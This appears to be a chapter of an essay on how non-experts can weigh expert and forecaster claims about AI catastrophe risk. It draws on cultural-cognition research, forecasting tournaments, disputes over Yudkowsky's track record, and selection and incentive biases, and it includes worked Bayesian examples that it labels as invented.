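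The authors were fictional, and each had a doctorate from one elite university, a professorship at another and membership of the US National Academy of Sciences. Participants also read an extract from the book. Some read a version in which the author called the risk high, and others read one in which the same man, with the same career, called it low.

When the climate scientist described global warming as real, dangerous and caused by humans, 88% of egalitarian communitarians accepted him as an expert, but only 23% of hierarchical individualists did. When he argued that the evidence was too weak to justify alarm, hierarchical individualists were more likely than egalitarian communitarians to accept him. The groups also split over guns and, less sharply, over nuclear waste. The credentials were the same whichever position the expert took, so they cannot explain the difference.

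Kahan and colleagues call this tendency the cultural cognition of risk, meaning that people form beliefs about dangers that fit their values. It can make each side sincerely believe that the experts agree with it, because people who dismiss the scientists they disagree with are left mostly with scientists who share their view. In the same study, people's values also predicted what they thought most scientists believed.

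In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Elizabeth Anderson argues that ordinary citizens are capable of judging which scientists to trust, but that many Americans are not disposed to do it well. She blames irresponsible news media, social circles divided by party, and cultural cognition.

#### Telling people that the experts agree

In most experiments, telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change has worked. It should have failed or even backfired if people always rejected experts whose conclusions they disliked. Kahan criticized an early experiment by van der Linden and colleagues that found such messages work, and they defended their finding in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* (2017). The original experiment had 1,104 participants, only 115 of whom were in the comparison group. The researchers repeated it with 6,301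 participants, split evenly between the two groups, and found that the message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement, their own belief in human-caused climate change, their worry and their support for public action.

The effects on belief are small, however. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) involved 10,527 people, who on average underestimated the 97% agreement among climate scientists by about 12 percentage points. Telling them the figure corrected much of this error, raising their estimates by nearly half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). It changed their own beliefs about climate change by only a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and did not directly increase support for public action. The message worked better among right-leaning people and those with little trust in climate scientists.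 About two-thirds of participants had degrees, so the samples were not representative.

These results and Kahan's can both be right. His participants judged one scientist whose view they had just read, while participants in the later studies learned the combined view of a whole profession. It is easier to dismiss one scientist than 97% of them. Van der Linden and colleagues also accept that values and evidence can both influence a person at the same time, and that the message may backfire among a few people with extreme motives.

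Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, help explain why reactions differ. In a survey, they asked 2,545 Americans to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans were causing climate change. At each level, people rated their own belief, the scientists' skill at finding the truth, and the scientists' bias.

Among the 847 people who received no other information, each extra percentage point of agreement raised belief by about a quarter of a point on average. It also made the scientists who agreed seem both more skilled and more biased. That combination is reasonable, since a field might agree because its members are good at their work or because they share a prejudice. For about 26% of participants, more agreement lowered belief on average. People whose opinion of the scientists' skill rose were the most likely to be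 persuaded. In a separate group, a paragraph about the long history of climate science raised belief by about two more points, apparently by making the scientists look more competent.

These lessons from climate change apply only partly to AI, because expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary too widely for anyone to claim truthfully that 97% agree. A campaign could honestly report agreement only on a narrower point, such as the view of most of Field's respondents that technical researchers should be concerned. People might then mistake this for agreement that disaster is likely.

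#### Trust in AI scientists

Surveys published in 2025 by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. A major reason was that many people did not think AI scientists took enough care to avoid unintended consequences. Opinions of AI scientists were less divided by political party than opinions of climate scientists.

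A person can doubt an AI scientist's prudence without doubting their competence. They could trust the scientist's account of what a model can do but distrust the assurance that it is safe to release. People who think this way will discount reassurance from inside the industry more than warnings, so they may consider the people giving warnings better experts for reasons unrelated to what either side knows.

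The weaker party divide on AI matters because Kahan's experiment dealt with subjects on which Americans had already taken sides. Still, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious in YouGov's September poll. If that gap widens, more people may choose their AI experts by party.

### When it is reasonable to doubt an expert who disagrees

It can be rational to think less of an expert for disagreeing with you, even though Kahan's participants look irrational for doing so. If a stranger with a medical degree tells you that smoking is harmless, you should consider it slightly more likely than before that smoking is harmless, but also trust the degree less.

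A worked example shows how large each change should be. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to the claim that AI will cause a disaster killing at least 50 people by 2031. A speaker then asserts it. From the speaker's credentials, the reader thinks there is a 70% chance that she is a real expert on the question. Experts are right about such claims 90% of the time, and non-experts 50% of the time, which is no better than a coin toss. (All these numbers are invented.) The speaker could have asserted the claim in four situations:

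| | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker is an expert | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.126 | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.056 |
| Speaker is not an expert | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.030 | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.120 |

The four numbers add up to 0.332, the total probability that she would assert the claim. Dividing by that total gives the reader's new opinions:

- Probability that the claim is true: (0.126 + 0.030) / 0.332 ≈ 47%
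- Probability that she is an expert: (0.126 + 0.056) / 0.332 ≈ 55%

The reader should more than double the probability of the disaster and lower his opinion of the speaker from 70% to 55%. If she had denied the claim, he should have cut the probability to about 7% and raised his opinion of her to about 78%. If our own view had some basis, someone's agreement with it is some evidence that they know what they are talking about.

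This makes Kahan's result harder to interpret. In the example, anyone who initially gave the claim less than about a 14% chance of being true would conclude that the speaker was probably not an expert. Two groups with different starting beliefs could therefore give opposite answers about the same professor even if both reasoned correctly. The split between 88% and 23% shows that people used the scientist's conclusion to judge his expertise, but working out how much of that was a mistake would require knowing what they believed beforehand and why.

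#### Where doubt becomes motivated reasoning

Under this calculation, a reader can have some doubt about the speaker but can't ignore her. If he lowers his opinion of her and leaves his estimate of the probability of disaster at 20%, he has treated her view as no more informative than a coin toss, although he still thinks she is more likely than not an expert. This is probably the most common form of the error. People who say "He would say that, he's a doomer" or "she's just an industry optimist" treat a reason to give someone's view less weight as a reason to give it none.

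A subtler mistake is to count the disagreement twice. After lowering the speaker's chance of being an expert to 55%, the reader might go back to his original 20% and update it using that lower figure. He would get 39% instead of 47%. But the 55% is already lower because she made a claim he found unlikely, so he shouldn't use it to discount the same claim again.

More evidence should also be able to restore her reputation. If a second speaker, with equally good credentials and no connection to the first, makes the same claim, the probability of the disaster should rise to about 76%, and the first speaker's chance of being an expert should recover to about 69%, almost where it began. If a reader instead loses trust in the second speaker as well, then a third and a fourth, and never reconsiders the first, experts can no longer change his opinion. He can justify this only if he has good reason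 to think they are all repeating one another, which is Goldman's point about followers, and he should be as ready to suspect the experts on his own side of doing the same.

If the reader chose the starting figure of 20% because the alternative frightened him, or because his friends laugh at people who worry about AI, his answer would reflect what he wanted to believe even if every later step were correct. The same is true of someone who started at 80% because being alarmed felt responsible. One precaution is to write down what would make someone an expert on the exact question before finding out what that person thinks.

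## Weighing a track record

Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence a novice can have about an expert. The psychologist Philip Tetlock came to distrust credentials early in his career. In the 1980s, he noticed that respected analysts with excellent credentials disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which made him wonder what the word "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

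A US intelligence research agency later sponsored a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says the tournament demonstrated that scoring forecasts can identify people who forecast substantially better than a baseline. The best of them became known as superforecasters. Their skill may not extend to AI. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI system that makes forecasts, says that superforecasting ability in one domain does not necessarily transfer to others, and that experts often forecast poorly in their own field.

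### Credentials against records

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested the two kinds of evidence against each other in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October and brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats to humanity, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. (Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its table lists 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI risk.)

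*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages of the debate. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone debated again before submitting new forecasts. Participants could win prizes for good written reasons as well as rewards for accuracy.

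Hadshar reports these median forecasts:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction is about eight times as high. For 2030, the ratios are 35 and 200, although both groups thought a disaster on that scale very unlikely so soon. Estimates this small are also sensitive to how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, which commenters discuss under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, estimates of extinction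 risk were about a million times lower when the question used odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. Experts and superforecasters are probably less affected by the format, but nobody had tested this.

Different expectations about technology explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked some participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times as high as the superforecasters'.

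Four months of argument changed few minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions whose answers would come too late to embarrass them. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. The difference between near and distant forecasts has another possible explanation, because someone who thinks AI becomes deadly only once it far surpasses people should also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later.

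The tournament was also an imperfect test of credentials. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat. According to a comment on the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, said he didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning (quoted in Scott Alexander's blog post *The Extinction Tournament*, 2023).

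The organisers asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters. Despite their differences, both gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters had given AI disasters low probabilities.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. These covered AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and chance could easily have produced that difference.

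Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Having knowledge or forecasting practice therefore made a large difference, but it mattered little which one a participant had.

Individual participants still failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A person can seem skilled on such questions by predicting more of the same.

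Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, several times the gap between the groups. For a better forecast, combining several people's estimates therefore matters more than choosing between experts and superforecasters. But even the medians did not clearly beat the trend rule. Taking a median cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares.

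The AI questions exposed a shared error. Both groups gave low probabilities to what happened:

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
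| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 600,000 from experts and 320,000 from superforecasters. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. They may have been more accurate on AI because they understood it better, or just because they were more willing to believe in new technology. Different specialists answered the two sets of questions, so we can't tell from these results which explanation is right.

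An earlier contest doesn't settle the question, because accounts of it agree that the forecasts were too low but disagree about who underestimated progress more. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had professional forecasters predict scores on MATH and MMLU, and he repeated the exercise for 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins and did so again in the second year, while machine learning researchers improved. But according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters.

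#### Accuracy and views on extinction

The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero. A reader therefore cannot use the 38 answers to choose between a 3% and a 0.38% chance of extinction.

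This does not prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-range questions. Participants differed little in accuracy compared with the gap between them and the public, and such a narrow range of skill makes any relationship harder to detect. There is also some weak evidence against the superforecasters' low estimates. A commenter on the institute's announcement observed that several forecasters with outstanding recent records, including a group called Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but admitted that the sample was tiny and not chosen systematically.

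Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet, so the organisers also asked people to predict what the other participants would forecast and rewarded the most accurate, a method called reciprocal scoring. The best fifth of superforecasters at this task put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the best fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%, both well below their groups' medians. If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events, this result gives the sceptics some support.

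But only five AI experts were in that top fifth. Superforecasters also scored higher because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts' forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already conceded that good substitutes for long-run outcomes are "elusive".

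### What the gold medal was worth

The mathematics result shows how much a single outcome should change a reader's opinion of two forecasters. The experts gave it 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' picture of AI progress is:

8.6 / 2.3 ≈ 3.7

A reader who had thought the two pictures equally credible should now give the experts' picture odds of 3.7 to 1, or a probability of about 79%. But both forecasts were poor. Their Brier scores were (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84 and (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. A third group that had expected a gold medal would have gained credibility relative to both.

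The same calculation gives ratios of about 2.3 for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU and 2.2 for QuALITY. Multiplying these by the medal's ratio, as if the four results were independent, would give about 65 and raise the reader's confidence in the experts' picture to more than 98%.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if, under each group's view, learning one result would not change the chance of the next. These results fail that condition because all four depended on how quickly AI models improved. For example, experts might see a 25% chance of rapid improvement and superforecasters 10%, with rapid improvement guaranteeing a high score on every test and slow improvement guaranteeing a low one. The first high score then has a ratio of 25/10 = 2.5. After seeing it, both groups know that improvement is rapid and are certain the next score will be high, so the next ratio is 1. After four high scores the combined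 ratio is still 2.5, whereas using 2.5 for every score and multiplying would have given about 39.

Real tests are linked less tightly than that. A model might read long texts well and still fail at olympiad problems, so each result added some evidence. The combined ratio is probably between 3.7 and 65, but a more precise figure would require each group's joint forecasts, such as the chance of a gold medal given a high score on MATH. Whatever its value, the ratio applies to the speed of AI progress, not to the chance that AI kills people.

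Some of the remaining questions will add evidence in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour if he does, but only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09, in the superforecasters' favour if he does not. The asymmetry is even greater for the extinction forecasts. If humanity reaches 2100 without AI having destroyed it, the ratio will favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by only about 1.03.

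### Why the two sides differ

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a more intensive approach, an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not, and asked them to work out together why they disagreed. The worried participants were experts whom staff at the project's funder and other effective altruists had recommended. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts.

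Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The worried group's median was 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the worried group, and many participants who had changed their estimates said the project's arguments were not the reason. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4.

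Misunderstanding was not the main problem, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The researchers also looked for cruxes, meaning questions with answers by 2030 that would change people's minds about 2100. One of their examples describes a worried person who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance of some event. If the event happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if not she will raise it to 29.7%. The average of these, weighted by their chances, equals her present estimate:

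(0.20 × 6.2%) + (0.80 × 29.7%) ≈ 25%

A person who expects to become less worried on average should already be less worried. A useful crux moves both sides a long way towards each other.

The best crux that both sides shared was whether METR, an evaluation group, or a similar body would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even the answer to this would be expected to narrow the gap for a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Commonly argued topics, such as AI's near-term economic effects, were worse cruxes. The worried group most wanted evidence about whether researchers were learning to make AI follow human intentions, while the sceptics most wanted evidence about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power.

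Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90%, and the worried group put it at 88%. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes, including a great loss of life or of well-being, while the worried group saw a 40% chance.

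These numbers came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent species to be similarly bad for us. A few years of test scores can't refute either assumption.

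The researchers chose the 22 participants for their disagreement, so the group cannot represent everyone who debates AI. But the project suggests why a good record on questions about the next few years would not settle the argument about risk over the century. One of the sceptics also wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", which shows how easily outsiders misread a low number.

### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

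In a forecasting tournament, everyone answers the same questions. A famous individual usually has no such record, so somebody has to piece one together from old essays and debates and decide what to include.

Garfinkel (2022), who studies the governance of AI, weighed Eliezer Yudkowsky's track record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Yudkowsky helped found the institute that Soares now heads, and the two wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* together. He has no conventional credentials, so those who defer to him do so because of his arguments and record. By 2022 he was saying that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel, whose own estimate of the risk this century was a low to middle single-digit percentage, argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of anyone else who is clever and has thought about the subject for a long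 time.

Two of his examples are predictions that clearly failed. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom) to arrive "no later than 2010" and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI smarter than humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

The third example comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team with modest computers discovering a few deep insights and producing an AI that could rewrite its own code and soon transform the world. Progress since then has relied on enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel also criticises Yudkowsky for suggesting that the economy might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. But Garfinkel acknowledges in a footnote that when Hanson proposed that figure,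 Yudkowsky answered that it "doesn't sound right" except perhaps for a final phase, after years of slower improvement.

The remaining examples are about arguments, not events. Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky's case for AI risk in the early 2010s had important gaps, yet Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% at the time. Garfinkel also thinks Yudkowsky later relied on a weak argument from the mathematics of rational choice and has never publicly reckoned with his mixed record. A reader who disagrees with Garfinkel about the arguments will not count these as errors.

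#### Picking the worst examples

Garfinkel admits that he chose examples that make Yudkowsky look bad, and that a full review would be more favourable. He defends the choice by arguing that Yudkowsky often draws attention to his own successes and already has many admirers. He also warns that he had not reread everything he described and saw about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something.

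How much this matters depends on the way an example got onto the list. Suppose an overconfident forecaster's dramatic predictions fail 60% of the time and a careful one's fail 20% of the time. If someone draws three predictions at random and all three failed, the likelihood ratio in favour of "overconfident" is (0.6 / 0.2)³ = 27. Now suppose a critic searches twenty years of writing for three failures. He might succeed 95% of the time with the overconfident writer, but also 60% of the time with the careful one, who has written just as much. The ratio is then only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. (All these percentages are invented.)

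Garfinkel's list is stronger than the 1.6 suggests, because the first two failures were central to Yudkowsky's work at the time. They also closely resemble his present claim, since in each case he gave a high probability to an imminent transformation that most people did not expect. His youth partly excuses them, though Garfinkel replies that 20 is not that young and that early habits of thought tend to persist.

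#### Original thinkers and reliable numbers

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in the comments that anyone who opens up a new subject will have a mixed record. People with cleaner records have often avoided making large claims. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but would still defer to the general direction of his views more than to almost anyone else's. He proposed correcting for the overconfidence and then giving the result substantial weight.

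He illustrated this with a project whose value depends on a few of Yudkowsky's key claims. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of them and other researchers 10%. Halve the 90% to allow for overconfidence, and give the result 30% of the weight:

(0.3 × 45%) + (0.7 × 10%) = 20.5%

Giving Yudkowsky's view some weight makes the project look about twice as valuable. Ngo thinks a factor of two rarely decides whether such a project should be funded, so identifying the right considerations matters more than getting the number right.

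Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, answered that the number can matter enormously. If the chance that AI kills everyone is 99.99%, as he guessed Yudkowsky believes, preventing an extinction-level pandemic helps in only one case in 10,000. At 50%, it helps in half of them, so a funder choosing between AI safety and pandemic prevention would reach the opposite conclusion.

Garfinkel replied by separating the question of whether Yudkowsky is an unusually original thinker, which he did not dispute, from the question of whether Yudkowsky's probabilities deserve unusual weight. This distinction seems right, because someone can be the first to see a danger and still be a poor judge of its size. Ngo still has a good point about which ideas to study. Ngo also cited the many effective altruists who had moved towards Yudkowsky's position over ten years. By Goldman's test, their shift is good evidence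 only if they would have noticed had he been wrong, but many of them learned the subject from his writing.

### A sceptic's record

The same standard applies to Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate. Hanson doubted that one small team could suddenly leap ahead of the world, and argued that Yudkowsky underrated the importance of computing power and "content", which today would mean data. Garfinkel judges that Hanson's view fits the following decade of AI better than Yudkowsky's does.

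Hanson also misjudged how AI would develop. He praised Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by having people write down a huge number of facts and rules. Garfinkel now considers Cyc a clear dead end. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw deep learning, the method behind current AI, and Garfinkel accepts that Yudkowsky was more reasonable than Hanson on some other points.

If Hanson's record looks better than Yudkowsky's, that is partly because Garfinkel was not searching for Hanson's mistakes. Hanson's sceptical claims were also safer. "Progress will not be sudden" has no deadline and can go unrefuted for decades, whereas "no later than 2010" could be proved wrong on a known date. And Hanson's success was in predicting how AI would develop. Gradual progress that depends on large data centres could still end in serious harm, so that success gives him only modest authority on the risk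 of harm.

A more recent sceptical claim was tested more quickly. In 2025 Robert de Neufville, who writes a newsletter on forecasting, argued that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and suspected that they might be the wrong tool for the job. In August 2026 he wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) that the models were now close. The Forecasting Research Institute had announced in July that AI forecasters were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its test, and AI held five of the top ten places in a contest that summer.

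De Neufville thinks his original statement was probably true when he made it, and he may be right, since it described the present. His suspicion about what the technology could become lasted about a year. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, which gives him a reason to praise them now, but he deserves credit for quoting his old view and revising it in public.

### Checks for any record

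To judge an impressive prediction, a reader first needs to know when the person made it and when it was supposed to come true. A forecast whose deadline has not passed, such as Dario Amodei's warning about office jobs, cannot yet count for or against its author.

A record should also be complete. The tournament and the AI Digest survey come close, because the organisers fixed the questions and counted all the answers. For a public figure, a reader can at least look for a list of predictions the person drew up before the outcomes were known, or compare an admirer's list with a critic's. If neither exists, a few striking successes should not outweigh the same number of striking failures.

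Next comes difficulty. Anyone who has said every January since 2010 that AI would not kill a million people that year has been right every time, and so has anyone who copied them. One way to allow for this is to compare a forecaster's Brier score, *B*, with the score *B₀* that a simple rule would have earned on the same questions:

Skill = 1 − B / B₀

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one who only matches the rule has a skill of 0. If extending the trend would have scored 0.12 and a commentator scored 0.15, her skill is 1 − 0.15/0.12 = −0.25, and the reader would have done better by extending the trend. When the rule scores a perfect 0, as it does for the yearly prediction that AI will not kill a million people, the formula requires dividing by zero, and the question was too easy to reveal any skill.

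The last check is how closely the old questions resemble the new one. Here is how the records fare on all four:

| Record | Dated | Complete | Difficult | Close to near-term harm from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament participants, 38 questions | Yes | Yes, for questions with known outcomes | Partly: individuals did not beat the trend | The AI questions concerned progress, not harm |
| Yudkowsky, as Garfinkel presents him | The first two examples | No, chosen because they look bad | Yes | Partly: he forecast extinction, but from nanotechnology |
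| Hanson in the 2008 debate | Made in 2008, but without deadlines | No | Yes | No, mainly about how AI would develop |
| De Neufville on AI forecasters | A claim about 2025 | No, one claim | Moderately | No |

None of these people has a long, complete record of forecasting harm from AI, and nearly no one else in the debate does either. A reader can still use a partial record to judge forecasts on similar questions. Someone who has forecast AI models' test scores well deserves the most trust about next year's scores, somewhat less about what criminals will do with the models, and even less about extinction.

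Nobody knows how steeply forecasting accuracy declines beyond short-range questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that researchers need to learn how this success "decays" on other kinds, such as questions about what would happen if some event came first. Human forecasters' records don't show how steep the decline is either. Until someone measures it, an excellent score on short-range questions is a reason to listen to a person's estimate of AI risk, but not to adopt it unchanged.

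## Allowing for selection and motive

Hardly anyone has a long record of forecasting harm from AI, so readers often have to rely on the opinions of people who study or build it. Those people chose their work, and most of them stand to gain or lose from what the public believes about the risk. Both facts can skew the opinions readers encounter, even if everyone giving them is honest.

### The paradox of expert opinion

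*The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the best-informed opinions tend to be the most distorted by selection. Few people spend years on string theory, for example, unless they already find it promising, yet they are the people most of us would ask whether it is true. Selection may also explain why about 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards belief in God, compared with 16% of all the philosophers who answered the same survey. The percentages can't show whether believers are more likely to choose the subject or studying the arguments persuaded them.

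Suppose 1,000 people are equally well informed about AI (all the numbers here are invented). A hundred of them put the risk of some disaster at 20%, and the other 900 put it at 1%. Half of the worried group go to work on AI safety, but only 2% of the others do. The field then has 50 members who say 20% and 18 who say 1%:

- Average in the field: (50 × 20% + 18 × 1%) / 68 ≈ 15%
- Average for everyone: (100 × 20% + 900 × 1%) / 1,000 = 2.9%

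The field's average, 15%, is about five times as high, although its members know no more than anyone else and nobody has lied or reasoned badly. The medians are even further apart, at 20% and 1%. Surveying more of the field would not help, because it would only measure the field's average more precisely.

Equally informed people can disagree because they have come across different evidence. According to the essay, this is enough to produce the paradox even among perfectly rational people with the same values, if they choose a field by how much they expect to learn from it about things that matter, and find a field more worthwhile the more they accept its premises.

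One commenter objected that, by Aumann's agreement theorem, people who know each other to be perfectly rational should end up agreeing. The essay's writer answered that such people would have to share every belief faster than they formed new ones. Another commenter thought string theory was a bad example, because physicists reliably come to agree once good evidence is available. This limits the paradox, because selection matters less in a field where experiments soon expose mistakes. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe get no such test.

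A reader who knew how often each group entered the field could correct the distortion by counting each member who says 20% as two people and each member who says 1% as fifty, which brings the average back to 2.9%. But nobody knows those rates, and the correction would be wrong if members had learned something from working in the field. Asking people for an estimate before they join and again some years later would help to separate selection from learning, although people might also change their estimates to fit in.

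### People who choose to build AI

The same 1,000 people could go to work for AI companies instead. Suppose 10% of the unworried group do so, but only 2% of the worried group, who mostly don't want to build something they consider dangerous. The companies' employees would then put the risk at about 1.4% on average:

(2 × 20% + 90 × 1%) / 92 ≈ 1.4%

A journalist who compared the safety field with the companies would find experts disagreeing by a factor of more than ten, entirely because of the careers they chose. Real companies are less sharply divided from the safety field, since some people join them hoping to make AI safer.

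Selection among builders also affects capability forecasts, but it pushes those upwards. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to take up AI research, and more likely still to work on AGI. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by the research group AI Impacts, reports that in one collection of past predictions, AGI researchers typically expected human-level AI around two decades sooner than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts concluded that experts probably expected it too early, but conceded that the AGI researchers might have known more. Its *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* adds another possible explanation, the planning fallacy, which is people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take.

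The predictions in that collection predate today's models. AI has since passed many tests sooner than forecasters expected, which suggests the optimists' expertise mattered more than AI Impacts thought. AI builders may therefore predict fairly well what AI will soon do and still, as a group, underrate the harm.

Even among people with the same job, those with dramatic forecasts are more likely to be heard. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, while the other five have no reason to. A reader who collected the predictions would find only early ones. The same thing happens when a reporter seeks comment on a looming danger, because people who see no danger have little to say.

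### What each side stands to gain

Accusations of bad faith usually mention only one of a speaker's interests. Most speakers have interests that pull both ways:

| Speaker | Reasons to overstate the risk | Reasons to understate it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | Grants, status, loyalty to colleagues, a sense of mission | Access to companies' models, friends and future jobs at the companies |
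| AI companies | Publicity, investment, rules that burden smaller rivals | Sales, fear of strict rules and lawsuits |
| Sceptics | For those who study AI's present harms, attention to those harms | Professional pride, comfort, a reputation for calm judgement |

In the autumn of 2026, critics mostly targeted the companies. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that warnings of extinction can advertise a technology's extraordinary power. Richard Seymour made the charge more harshly in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He thinks insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. He also thinks the warnings distract from damage AI is already doing. AP's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarms, but with motives unclear* (2026) suggested that the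 companies wanted money and political gains before the US midterm elections.

Sceptics get less of this scrutiny, though their motives are just as easy to find. People like to believe that nothing terrible will happen to them or their children. An engineer who has spent thirty years on neural networks may not want to hear that the work endangers everyone, and a commentator known for criticising hype would be embarrassed to start warning of catastrophe. Researchers who study bias or misinformation compete for money and attention with those who study extinction, so each group has a reason to belittle the other's subject.

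### How motivated reasoning works

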